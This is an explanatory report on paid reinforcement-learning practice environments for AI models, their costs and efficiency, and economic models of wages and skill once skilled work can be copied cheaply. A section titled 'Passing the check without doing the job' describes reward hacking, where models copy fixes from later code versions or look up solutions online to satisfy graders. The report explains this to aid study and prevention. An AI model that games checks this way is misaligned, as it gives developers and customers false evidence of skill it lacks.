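A copy of an ordinary website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a high-quality copy of a complex product like Slack at around $300,000. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, and exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones. But *The Training Grounds* (2026) cites a system, AutoEnv, in which coding agents write new environments for about $4 each.

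A cheap task can still be a waste of money, because the attempts are expensive. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the cost of 64 attempts at 500,000 tokens each. At $15 per million tokens, that is

64 × 500,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480.

A developer that uses the task in five training runs spends $2,400 on computing. Saving a few hundred dollars on the task makes little sense if a bad task wastes the whole $2,400. Erdil and colleagues predicted in August 2025 that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

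Their company, Mechanize, builds such tasks, so it benefits if developers accept this argument. The $15 is also a retail price. If running the model costs only 15% of that, the computing costs $360, though a developer short of chips also gives up the revenue those chips could have earned. The general point still holds, since even $360 is far more than $4.

Estimates of total spending vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing Venture Capital's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic actually spends tens of millions a year with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments. It forecasts that developers' spending will grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even fivefold growth would keep Anthropic's spending below $500 million, excluding other kinds of environment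 and anything it builds itself.

SemiAnalysis gives a much larger figure. According to 许's *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, its analysts said in a podcast that they expected the leading developers to budget more than $10 billion in 2026, with the best software tasks costing over $10,000 each. The article applies this estimate to data in general in one place and to practice environments in another, so it is probably safest to treat the figure as a rough upper one for environments alone.

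Compute still costs more than environments. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training compute in 2025, about four times the roughly $1 billion it had reportedly discussed spending on environments. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending $1 billion on compute and infrastructure about every nine days.

### What the practice has achieved

The most specific published result comes from Mercor, a company that hires experts to write tasks. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* says Mercor used 1,928 tasks to train Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. On a separate set of 480 tasks, the model's first-attempt success rate rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. At the usual prices, the training tasks would cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million. Mercor sells this kind of training, so it had a strong incentive to publish a favourable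 example.

OpenAI's GDPval test covers more ordinary work. Its more than 1,000 tasks, drawn from 44 occupations, include filling in a tax return and preparing slides for a client. Experts compare the model's work with that of a professional. GPT-5.2, the best model when Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026, tied with or beat the professional 71% of the time. The score doesn't show how much of the model's improvement came from practice, or how much of that practice was on similar tasks.

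There is less evidence that practice in one kind of work helps with another. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make, but that practice on them doesn't transfer as well to other abilities. *The Training Grounds* warns that an agent trained only in clean, predictable environments "falls apart in production". In Epoch AI's test on its own research work, described earlier, six leading models all fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Practice on a set of tasks clearly helps with similar ones, but researchers have largely not measured how much it helps with the rest of a job.

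### The case for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make the broadest case for training by practice. David Silver led much of DeepMind's work on Go, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They argue that developers are running out of high-quality human data in mathematics, coding and science, and that a model can't get far beyond people by imitating them. It needs data that improves as it does, which its own attempts can provide.

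One example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more. A proof-checking program provided the feedback, so nobody had to mark the proofs.

The source of the score is central to Silver and Sutton's argument. A model can't discover a cake that an expert underrates if the expert scores it by reading the recipe, but it can if people bake the cake and report how it tastes. Silver and Sutton call feedback like these taste reports a grounded reward. Other examples are exam results for a tutor and heart rate or sleep for a health assistant. They also want agents to learn continuously over months or years, instead of starting afresh with every conversation.

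Today's practice environments only partly allow agents to learn from their own experience. Most tasks are short and restart from the same point, and an expert's list of criteria is still a judgement made in advance. Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that the founders consider synthetic data "a big mistake".

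In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) of Mechanize make a more immediate proposal. They compare today's reinforcement learning to language models before GPT-3, when developers had to train a model separately for each narrow task. They expect training on thousands of varied environments to produce much more general skill. To get enough tasks, they suggest "replication training", in which the model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically. The grader compares the two programs' behaviour. There is a huge amount of software to copy, and copying a large program requires sustained, careful work.

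Barnett and colleagues estimate how much practice this would take. DeepSeek trained R1 on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of non-stop work at five minutes each. They estimate that R1's reinforcement learning used 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Using a thousand times more compute in the same way would require 6,000 years of tasks, which they round to 10,000.

Their compute figure for R1 looks too high. At $2 per chip-hour, DeepSeek's reported cost of $294,000 would pay for 147,000 chip-hours, which at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic could deliver at most about 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP. At a more realistic 20% of full speed, the same method gives around 35,000 years of tasks.

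Either amount would be expensive to buy. Ten thousand years is 88 million hours, or 11 million eight-hour tasks, which would cost $2–22 billion at $200 to $2,000 per task. Replication training is attractive because the software already exists and the original program can be used to check the model's copy. Barnett and colleagues admit that writing good tests would still take a lot of work, that programmers rarely have to copy a program exactly, and that the resulting models might be poor managers.

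### How little a long attempt teaches

Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying he was "bullish on environments" but "bearish on reinforcement learning specifically", the method used to train models in them.

Toby Ord's argument in Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) explains one reason for doubt. When a model learns by predicting text, every token provides some information, about 3 bits for most of the training. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.) In reinforcement learning, a model may write a million tokens and then find out only whether it passed. If its chance of passing is p, the result provides at most

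−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p) bits.

This is 1 bit when p is 50% and less for any other value. In the leap-year example, 4 of 64 attempts passed, so each result provided at most 0.34 bits, and all 64 together at most about 22 bits. If each attempt used 500,000 tokens, the model wrote 32 million tokens to get those 22 bits. Predicting 32 million tokens of text would have provided about 96 million bits.

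Ord points out several weaknesses in this comparison. The figures it uses are upper limits, and a model may learn less. A grader can provide more information by giving partial credit. Knowing whether a program works is also more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

Developers can also get more out of successful attempts by saving them and training later models on them as ordinary text, as in distillation. AlphaGo Zero largely avoided the problem because it learned from a target that its search produced for every move, as well as from the result of the game.

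Ord suspects that the low efficiency mainly limits the breadth of what models learn. Models learned about fashion and Ming dynasty politics from text prediction even when developers were interested in neither. Reinforcement learning may instead make models very good at the chosen tasks and much less good at others. Training a DeepMind system on one Atari game usually made it harder for the system to learn another. If Ord is right, developers will have to build environments for each kind of work they want models to do, which is expensive for rare jobs.

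In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also estimates how much additional training improves performance. On charts for OpenAI's o1, using 100 times more compute to run the model raised its score on a mathematics test from around 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. Matching the gain from 100 times more running compute would therefore take 10,000 (100²) times more reinforcement learning compute.

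*How well does RL scale*, an online version of the argument, extends this to the jumps from GPT-1 through GPT-4, where each model used about 100 times more training compute than the last. A gain similar to one of these jumps might need 1,000 times more running compute, and so a million (1,000²) times more reinforcement learning.

The low information per token doesn't by itself explain these poor returns. If reinforcement learning were always 10,000 times less efficient, it would start from a worse position but improve just as much with each tenfold increase in compute. For the returns to be lower, the inefficiency has to grow during training, which could happen as developers move on to longer tasks.

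Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the evidence is thin. OpenAI's charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis. In a much smaller-scale study, a newer algorithm improved more than twice as fast with added compute as GRPO did. Epoch AI also points out that a given level of ability gets cheaper over time. Scoring about 27% on a hard mathematics test took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December, at about a third of the cost. The exact figure of 10,000 is therefore doubtful, but learning from long tasks with a single score at the end still takes a lot of compute.

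### Passing the check without doing the job

In reinforcement learning, a model can also learn to satisfy the grader without doing the task, because both earn the same reward. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees named it as their main concern about quality. In some coding environments, the repository still contained later versions of the code, so the model could look up the fix. In others, the model could find the solution online.

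Suppose three of the 64 attempts at the leap-year bug fix it properly and five copy the answer from a later version of the code. If only these eight pass, five-eighths of the reward goes to copying, and the next version of the model will copy more often. Its score will rise even if it gets no better at fixing bugs, but copying won't work in a customer's codebase, where there is no later version to copy from.

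Developers can remove the later versions, cut off internet access and read through suspicious attempts. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader robust. Barber and Denain reported that models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, but that preventing it was still the top priority.

Solutions that pass the tests without cheating can also be poor work. Several programs may pass the same tests, and one may be much easier to maintain, but training that rewards only passing the tests doesn't favour it. Silver and Sutton suggest that users' feedback could gradually correct a bad reward, much as people change a target when they notice others gaming it, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the right result.

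### Work that takes real time

Some feedback arrives slowly however fast the computers are. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years. Builders usually wait 28 days to run the standard strength test on concrete, and a building may settle for years. A shop finds out once a year how well it planned for Christmas, and a manager may not know for several years whether a promotion was a good decision.

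Suppose a share r of an apprenticeship has to happen in real time, while simulation speeds up the rest by a factor S. The whole apprenticeship then becomes shorter by a factor of

1 ÷ (r + (1 − r) ÷ S).

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If 20% of a ten-year apprenticeship must happen in real time and the rest goes 100 times faster, the overall speedup is 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.008) = 4.8, and the apprenticeship takes two years and a month. An infinitely fast simulator would save only that last month, so the speedup cannot exceed 5.

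| Share in real time | Factor at S = 100 | Factor at S = 10,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 5% | 16.8 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Beyond a certain point, reducing the share that runs in real time helps much more than building a faster simulator. The 20% is only an example, and the true share will vary a lot between jobs. It should be small for programming, where tests run in seconds, and large for developing drugs. Records of past work can reduce it, because a model can read the results of old trials without waiting for them, but they can't show how patients will respond to a new drug.

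Silver and Sutton accept this limit. They note that even a drug designed with AI needs real trials, and that this may act as a "natural brake" on how fast AI can improve itself.

A leading model also has a short commercial life, so one that started the two-year apprenticeship would be out of date before finishing it. A developer would therefore have to save the records of real-time practice and train each new model on them.

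### Pooling what many instances learn

Thousands of instances of a trained model can work at once, and the developer can use what they all learn to update one set of weights. This speeds up learning when the model needs to see many cases, but not when the results take years to arrive. If there were enough patients, a thousand instances could see as many in less than a day as one instance would in two years. They would still have to wait five years for five-year survival rates, though they could follow a thousand times as many people.

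Say that of the 20% in real time, 15% consists of separate cases that 1,000 instances can share and 5% is unavoidable waiting. With the rest 100 times faster, the factor becomes

1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.15 ÷ 1,000 + 0.80 ÷ 100) = 17.2,

and the ten years shrink to seven months. The upper limit rises from 5 to 20.

Ord quotes Steve Newman's objection that one bit of learning per month is slow progress for a model practising month-long projects. Pooling also partly answers this objection, because a million instances would provide up to a million bits a month. Each bit still takes the same amount of compute, but if the instances are doing paid work, customers have already paid for most of it.

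By 2026, developers were already collecting records of how people use a product, training on them in batches and releasing new versions. Kourabi and Patel say this lets Cursor and Windsurf, two makers of coding tools, train competitive models without the resources of a leading laboratory. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* cites Cursor's Composer One as a model optimised for its maker's product and recommends that other companies build up their know-how in a model's weights in the same way. Sequoia is an investor, and its page gives no figures for how much a model gains. Waymo similarly trains on the drives its cars record.

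None of this amounts to thousands of instances continuously learning a profession on the job and sharing what they learn. Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that language models typically carry little or no information from one conversation to the next. Oak Lab aims to achieve continual learning but has not yet done so.

Real work also lacks much of the repetition and feedback that make a practice environment useful. An instance can't treat the same patient 64 times and compare the results, and often nobody records whether its advice was right. The most valuable lessons may also be confidential. A law firm may be reluctant to let rivals use a model that has learned from its cases, even if it would happily use one that has learned from other firms' cases.

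## Hanson's copied workers: what theory says about wages and skill

A law firm that refuses to share its cases is keeping its skill scarce. In the 1990s Robin Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University, concluded that if people could copy a trained lawyer, lawyers' pay would fall to roughly the cost of running one more copy. Other economists are more hopeful, mostly because they assume different things will stay scarce.

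### The copied lawyer

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a working model of it on a computer before anyone can build human-level AI from scratch. An upload, as he called this model, has all the original person's skills, and a copy can start work at once. AI developers have taken a different route, but his argument depends on being able to copy a skilled worker, however the worker got those skills.

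His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer:

1. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy will have her skills but not her job or possessions, so it will have to find work.
2. She agrees if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. If lawyers earn far more than that, the copy can even borrow the cost of its own hardware and repay the loan from its wages.
3. The same reasoning applies to the next copy. She keeps agreeing until competition has pushed lawyers' wages down to the lowest she would accept for a copy.
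4. Lawyers who want more than that lose their work, although there are now more lawyers than before. Many of them are copies of her.

A few willing uploads can fill every job, because each can be copied as many times as needed. Everyone's wage then depends on the lowest wage that any capable upload will accept.

The argument holds only if copying is cheap and legal, factories build hardware as fast as demand for it grows, and the willing uploads don't agree among themselves to keep wages up. The work also has to suit large numbers of near-identical workers. Hanson thought contract law would, but he thought copies might do worse in creative trades because they think alike.

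In an interview, io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he described the resulting wage as a sum:

wage = hardware + training ÷ number of copies + entry payoff.

The first two terms are the marginal cost and the fixed cost per unit from the earlier formula for average cost. If training a doctor costs $500,000 and there are a million copies, training adds 50 cents to the cost of each copy. The entry payoff is the amount needed to induce a second capable worker to train for the job. Without a competitor, the first worker could charge just under what a human charges, however little it costs to run.

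In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of hardware once 1,000 people's brains are available for copying. Most wages would go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people. Extra pay for talent would largely disappear, since the most talented workers would be as plentiful as any others. In a passage Econlib quotes, Hanson adds that employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do today, because lawyers would no longer cost much more than janitors.

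A language model fits this argument better than an upload in one way, because nobody has to persuade it to work for low pay. But its owner decides how many instances to run and what to charge for them. Hanson's result therefore depends on competition between developers, which open-weight models provide after some months.

### A ceiling on wages

Copying also limits what people can earn. If an employer can buy the equivalent of an hour of a person's work from an AI developer for $10, that person can't charge much more than $10 an hour for long, though habits and contracts may delay the fall in pay.

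In 2026, Anthropic charges $20 per million output tokens for Opus 5.5. Software tasks took GPT-5 between 100,000 and 1 million tokens per hour of human work, and if Opus 5.5 needs about as many, the ceiling is

$20 × 0.1 = $2 to $20 × 1 = $20 an hour.

This ceiling is based on the developer's price. If Anthropic keeps 70–85% of that price as margin, running the model costs 30 cents to $6 for each hour of human work, and competition could lower the ceiling towards that cost. Falling token prices lower the ceiling further each year.

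Input tokens, failures and supervision raise the ceiling. By the earlier rule, trying AI first saves money only if a + v < s × w, where a is the price of the attempt, v the cost of checking it, s the chance of success and w the cost of having a person do the work. If checking an hour's work takes a share c of an hour at the same wage, v is c × w, and AI is cheaper only if w is above

a ÷ (s − c).

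| Success rate | Checking time per hour of work | Wage ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | $2–20 |
| 80% | 10 minutes | $3–32 |
| 46% | 10 minutes | $7–68 |
| 46% | 25 minutes | $46–462 |
| 46% | 30 minutes | none |

The 46% is the success rate of OpenAI's agents on its two-to-four-hour research tasks. In the last row, checking takes more time than the successes save, so the AI would not be worth using even if it were free.

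*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) makes a similar comparison with more kinds of risk. In its model, a firm gives a task to AI only if that is cheaper after allowing for the risks of both options. AI may produce unreliable output, breach regulations or damage the firm's reputation, while people may make errors, be absent or resign. A hospital could therefore sensibly pay a person $60 for work that an AI system would do for $5.

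### Skills that gain value from AI

The ceiling applies to tasks that AI can do. AI can raise pay for tasks it can't do, because people often need both kinds of work together. Economists call two things complements if more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if one can replace the other.

Suppose designing a house takes 90 hours of drawing and 10 hours of decisions with the client, all at $100 an hour, or $10,000 in total. If AI does the drawing for $500, the design costs $1,500 and each designer can take on ten times as many clients. If the lower price brings in more than ten times as many clients, designers become scarcer and can charge more for their ten hours. If it brings in fewer than that, designers have less work. Any gain to designers ends once AI can make the decisions with the client.

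Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* shows how both effects can occur in the same economy, one after the other. In its model, output depends on labour, ordinary computers and other capital, and intelligent machines count as labour. While those machines cost more than they could earn, nobody builds them, and wages rise in proportion to output per person, partly because ordinary computers improve. Once intelligent machines are worth building, investors keep adding them until another one earns no more than the same money invested in ordinary computers. Human wages then fall with the price of computers, which in Hanson's example halves every two years.

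Meanwhile, annual economic growth jumps from 4.3% to 45% with what Hanson calls conservative numbers. Horses went through a similar change, with carriages first raising demand for them and cars later replacing them.

In a more gradual version, computers take over one type of job after another. In Hanson's example, they go from doing a quarter of job types to three-quarters in four years, while output per person grows by 22% a year. His model makes human wages proportional to output per person multiplied by the share of jobs that people still do. Output per person rises 2.2-fold and the share falls from three-quarters to a quarter, so wages fall by about a quarter even though people could be getting much richer on average.

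*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why the first phase might last. Good accuracy is often cheap, but near-perfect accuracy can cost far more, so a firm may do best to automate most of a task and keep people for the rest. In work that involves interpreting images, the paper finds that the tasks worth automating account for only about 11% of the pay if each firm has to develop its own system. The share rises sharply when one system serves the whole economy, because its users split the development cost. Cheap copying therefore weakens the case for keeping people, because a developer with more customers can spend more on eliminating the last few errors.

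### Comparative advantage while chips are scarce

People can keep their jobs even if AI is better at everything, provided there isn't enough AI to do everything. This follows from the principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo developed to explain trade between countries.

Suppose a group of chips can produce, in an hour, either $60 of research or as much bookkeeping as a person does in three hours. Using the chips for bookkeeping means giving up $60 of research, or $20 for each hour of a bookkeeper's work. A company that is short of chips therefore gains by hiring any bookkeeper who charges less than $20 an hour. This case is realistic because demand for AI is growing faster than the supply of chips.

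But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a good wage. If chips become so plentiful that an extra hour of research is worth only $6, a bookkeeper can charge at most $2. That may be less than it costs to live, or less than it costs an employer to supervise the bookkeeper. People also need land, food and energy, and AI companies may bid up the prices of some of these.

Comparative advantage doesn't require AI to leave whole types of work to people either. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, points out that a trading partner much larger than the other may produce both goods and thereby set their relative prices. AI could do most of the world's bookkeeping as well as its research, and human bookkeepers would earn what it would cost to do their work on chips.

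Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a more pessimistic argument from diminishing returns. It starts from a standard formula for output,

Y = A × L^a × K^b,

where L is labour, K is capital and A is the level of technology. The competitive wage is a × Y ÷ L. Take a = 0.6 and b = 0.3 as an example. If AI multiplies the supply of labour tenfold and capital stays the same, wages fall by 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, they still fall by 21%, because a and b add up to less than 1. If they added up to exactly 1, wages would not fall at all. The second drop therefore depends on some other input, such as land, failing to keep up.

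*The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* argues that the outcome could also be good for workers. Even if capital could produce everything without people, it might still produce more with them. Wages could then rise as capital accumulates, even while labour's share of income shrinks.

### Human contact and accountability

Some customers want a person to do the work, even if an AI system might give equally good answers. A patient may value a nurse's company, and a client may want a lawyer who is personally responsible for the advice. In Hanson's growth model, wages can rise with the economy if people keep spending a fixed share of income on services that only humans can provide. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. Enough of this work could keep wages growing even if AI could do everything.

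Restrepo doubts that the human touch is irreplaceable. He describes an AI therapist that matches the world's best, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks whether people would still insist on a human. If they would not, the preference for human contact only raises the amount of computing that AI needs to compete. People who lose other work may also crowd into jobs that rely on human contact and push down the pay.

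Keeping a human accountable can also take little labour. If the law requires an accountant to sign every tax return, one accountant could sign 100 AI-prepared returns a day, and the others would need other work. Accountability stops protecting human jobs entirely if insurers or AI developers take on the liability and customers are satisfied with that.

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models how every firm can end up automated even though all would have made more profit if all had kept their staff. In the model, human teams help a firm to charge more, but the firm has to pay them whether or not business is good, while it pays for AI only when it has work. The teams spend much of their pay locally, which keeps other firms busy. If many firms automate, local demand falls and the remaining firms can no longer afford their teams. Once every firm has automated, none would gain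 by rehiring alone.

### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

These models mostly treat a job as a single skill, but real jobs combine difficult and simple tasks. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the effect of automation depends on which kind of task it removes.

Their argument rests on two assumptions. An expert can do everything a less expert worker can do, but not the reverse, and anyone who takes a job must be able to do all the tasks that machines have not taken over. It follows that:

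- If automation removes the simple tasks, the job becomes more expert on average. Fewer people qualify, and pay rises.
- If it removes the expert tasks, more people can do the job. Employment rises and pay falls.

When computers took over routine work from American clerks, the remaining work became more skilled for some and less skilled for others. Accounting clerks lost much of their basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks were left with counting and stocking after computers took over tasks such as checking stock against specifications and working out prices.

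| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

After adjusting for inflation, accounting clerks' pay rose by 39% while their numbers fell by 31%. Inventory clerks' pay fell by 13% while their numbers nearly tripled.

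Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations by comparing official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They counted a task as more expert if its description contained uncommon words that belong to a particular field. Occupations that lost expert tasks tended to have falling relative pay and growing employment, while those that lost simple tasks tended to have rising relative pay and shrinking employment. Apart from these changes in expertise, occupations that gained tasks tended to grow in both pay and employment. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may instead have shrunk because computers made each clerk so productive that employers needed fewer.

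Taxi driving is a simple example of a job losing its expert part. Satellite navigation replaced drivers' knowledge of the streets, and Thompson told MIT Sloan that this lowered wages but brought in many more drivers. Passengers' routes may have been as good as before, but knowing the streets was no longer a scarce skill.

In the model, pay in an expert occupation rises while machines take over the simpler parts of the work, then drops once machines can do the last expert task and anyone can enter. A radiologist or programmer whose pay rises with better AI therefore can't assume that the next improvement will raise it again. The model also assumes that some basic tasks will always need people. If robots and AI could do those too, there would be no jobs left for new entrants.

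New kinds of work may replace some of the lost expertise. Research by Autor and others, described in MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, found that new work creates demand for scarce skills and pays extra for them. Korinek and Suh doubt that this helps once AI is general enough. They argue that new jobs merely recombine the very small steps that make up existing work, so an AI system that can do every step can do the new jobs too. Writing instructions for AI, for example, was a new job, but it consists of reading, judging and rewriting text.

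### Pay measured in compute

Restrepo, a Yale economist who also advises Anthropic, considers what happens when AI can do all work and computing power keeps growing. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without it, and supplementary if it can. Energy production is a likely bottleneck, while live entertainment may be supplementary. In this scenario, AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, but some supplementary work may remain entirely human.

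In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + C).

Q is the compute available, C is the compute it would take to reproduce everything people do, and A is the output per unit of compute. A person whose work would take x units of compute to reproduce earns A × x, which is exactly the wage ceiling described earlier. People in supplementary work that isn't automated earn less than this ceiling, since otherwise automating their work would be profitable.

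Labour's share of income is C ÷ (Q + C), where C is the computing power equivalent to all human workers and Q is the computing power available to AI. The share falls towards zero as Q grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ FLOP a second, which puts five billion workers at 5 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a second. He puts the world's current capacity at 10²¹, but OpenAI alone had about that much in 2025, so 10²² is a better starting point. If capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for raw computing power, AI would match all human workers in about 7 to 14 years, and labour's share would then be one half. This estimate assumes that AI can do everything by then, that it is as efficient as a brain and that the growth continues.

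Pay need not fall when labour's share does. Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. But the proof assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needed land or energy, it would have to compete for them with the AI economy. This largely explains why Hanson reaches a gloomier conclusion. In his model, doubling every input less than doubles output, so the value of an extra worker falls as machines multiply.

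Even in Restrepo's model, some people lose. Pay adjusts gradually if chips are the main constraint, but if the constraint is software, the pay of people with a scarce skill can drop suddenly when a new AI model acquires it. Before that, they may earn a large premium because everyone else's work has become cheap and theirs hasn't.

### A race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh ask how wages would change on the way to full automation. In their model, capital can do automated tasks and people have to do the rest. People stay scarce, and well paid, as long as there is more capital per automated task than labour per remaining task. If K and L are the amounts of capital and labour, this holds while the automated share of tasks is below

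K ÷ (K + L).

In their simulations, wages depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. The simulations start with capital K = 4.6, labor L = 1 and 61% of tasks automated. If automation passed 82% of tasks (K ÷ (K + L), or 4.6 ÷ 5.6) before capital grew, people would have to compete with machines for the same tasks, and their wages would end up 64% below the starting level. Doubling capital first would raise that limit to 90%.

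| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks a year | Grow by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at first, then few | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

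The last scenario may be the most useful for judging events. A sharp fall in wages wouldn't prove that human work had permanently lost its value, because investment could catch up later. The baseline scenario shows that wages can also rise for a period before they collapse.

Limited natural resources make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed supply of minerals that accounts for 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, because the minerals limit how much capital is worth building. Automating research has the opposite effect, raising the returns to both labour and capital. They also find that slowing automation could benefit workers substantially but would reduce output by a growing share. Korinek and Suh assumed the speeds of automation in these simulations, so the dates are illustrations, not forecasts.

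### Superstars and the owners of copies

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why a few people in some professions earn far more than others who are almost as good. Before recordings, a town would hire a local singer. Recordings let the best singer serve every town at once for little extra cost, so listeners had no reason to settle for the second best, and small differences in talent led to large differences in income.

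AI could do the same for other professions. If a tax adviser can handle 5,000 clients instead of 50 with AI's help, the best advisers can take most of the market. Similarly, in Korinek and Suh's model, when some workers are harder to automate than others, an ever smaller group of superstars earns ever higher wages while most workers' skills lose value. The effect lasts only as long as the superstars offer something AI can't do alone.

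Who earns the income from copies also depends on who owns them. A singer can own the rights to a recording, but an adviser whose work helped to train a model usually doesn't own any of it. The developer is then in the superstar's position, but only until a competitor offers something just as good. In *The Age of Em*, the most-copied people are superstars by total income, although each copy earns little more than the cost of its hardware.

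The models give different answers about who receives the income:

| Model | Main recipients |
|---|---|
| Hanson | Owners of capital, including those who lend to the copies |
| Autor and Thompson | The remaining experts if simple tasks go, new entrants if expert tasks go |
| Restrepo | Owners of computing power |
| Korinek and Suh | Owners of capital, and of land or minerals if these limit growth |
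| Banerjee and Wang | The AI supplier, which takes a larger share of each sale when firms automate |
| Rosen | The stars, or whoever owns the copies |

Most people own little apart from their ability to work, so these differences matter a lot. Suppose an economy produces $100 per person, of which $66 is wages and $34 is income from capital, roughly Korinek and Suh's starting point. If output doubles and wages halve, wages come to $33 and capital income to $167. Income rises from $100 to $200 for somebody with an average share of the capital, and falls from $66 to $33 for somebody with none.

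In 1994 Hanson advised people to prepare by spreading their savings over shares, property and other assets. This is sound advice, but it helps only people who have savings. He wanted governments to accept the copies, but thought that if voters forced politicians to act, taxing the copies and compensating the losers would be better than banning copying. He also warned that especially heavy taxes might be unwise and that political systems have often failed to make such deals. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out the income from it.

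## Support agents, programmers and doctors: what has happened to human skill so far

By late 2026, researchers could compare some of these predictions about wages and skill with payroll records, job advertisements and hospital data. The evidence is still early, since ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. It is also hard to separate the effects of AI from those of higher interest rates, more remote work and the end of a pandemic hiring boom over the same period.

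### Customer support: novices catch up

The best-known evidence that AI can pass on experts' skill comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 agents who handled support for a large business software company. The company introduced an assistant based on GPT-3 in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet have it. The assistant read each customer chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

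With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30% more, while the most skilled worked slightly faster but had slightly worse conversations. (The 2023 draft gave 14% and 35% for the first two figures.) Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

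The assistant seems to have spread the habits of good agents. Less skilled agents began to write more like skilled ones, and agents who followed its suggestions most closely improved most. Some of the improvement was real learning, because agents still did better than before during outages of the assistant. The gains were largest on fairly rare problems, where an agent has had little practice but the system's training data contains enough examples.

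An AI assistant that helps novices more than experts makes experience less valuable to an employer. Suppose a novice resolves two problems an hour and an expert three. If the assistant adds 30% to the novice's output and nothing to the expert's, the expert's lead shrinks from 50% to 15%. The researchers had no data on wages or on whom the company hired, so whether pay changed in the same way is unknown.

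The best agents also increasingly followed the suggestions, even though this made their conversations slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that later versions of the system may then have fewer original answers to learn from. XCON similarly depended on experts, because Digital needed people who understood each new product to keep its rules up to date.

Later research broadly agrees about speed but is less clear about quality. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, where AI shortened chats and raised customers' ratings. The AI did not detectably reduce the number of customers who came back for more help, so the faster chats may not have solved more problems. It also appeared to disrupt the best agents' work.

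Brynjolfsson and colleagues review experiments on other kinds of work, in which AI also tended to help weaker performers most. Programmers with an AI assistant finished a small coding task twice as fast. Management consultants did some tasks better with GPT-4, but using it could worsen their work on tasks beyond its abilities.

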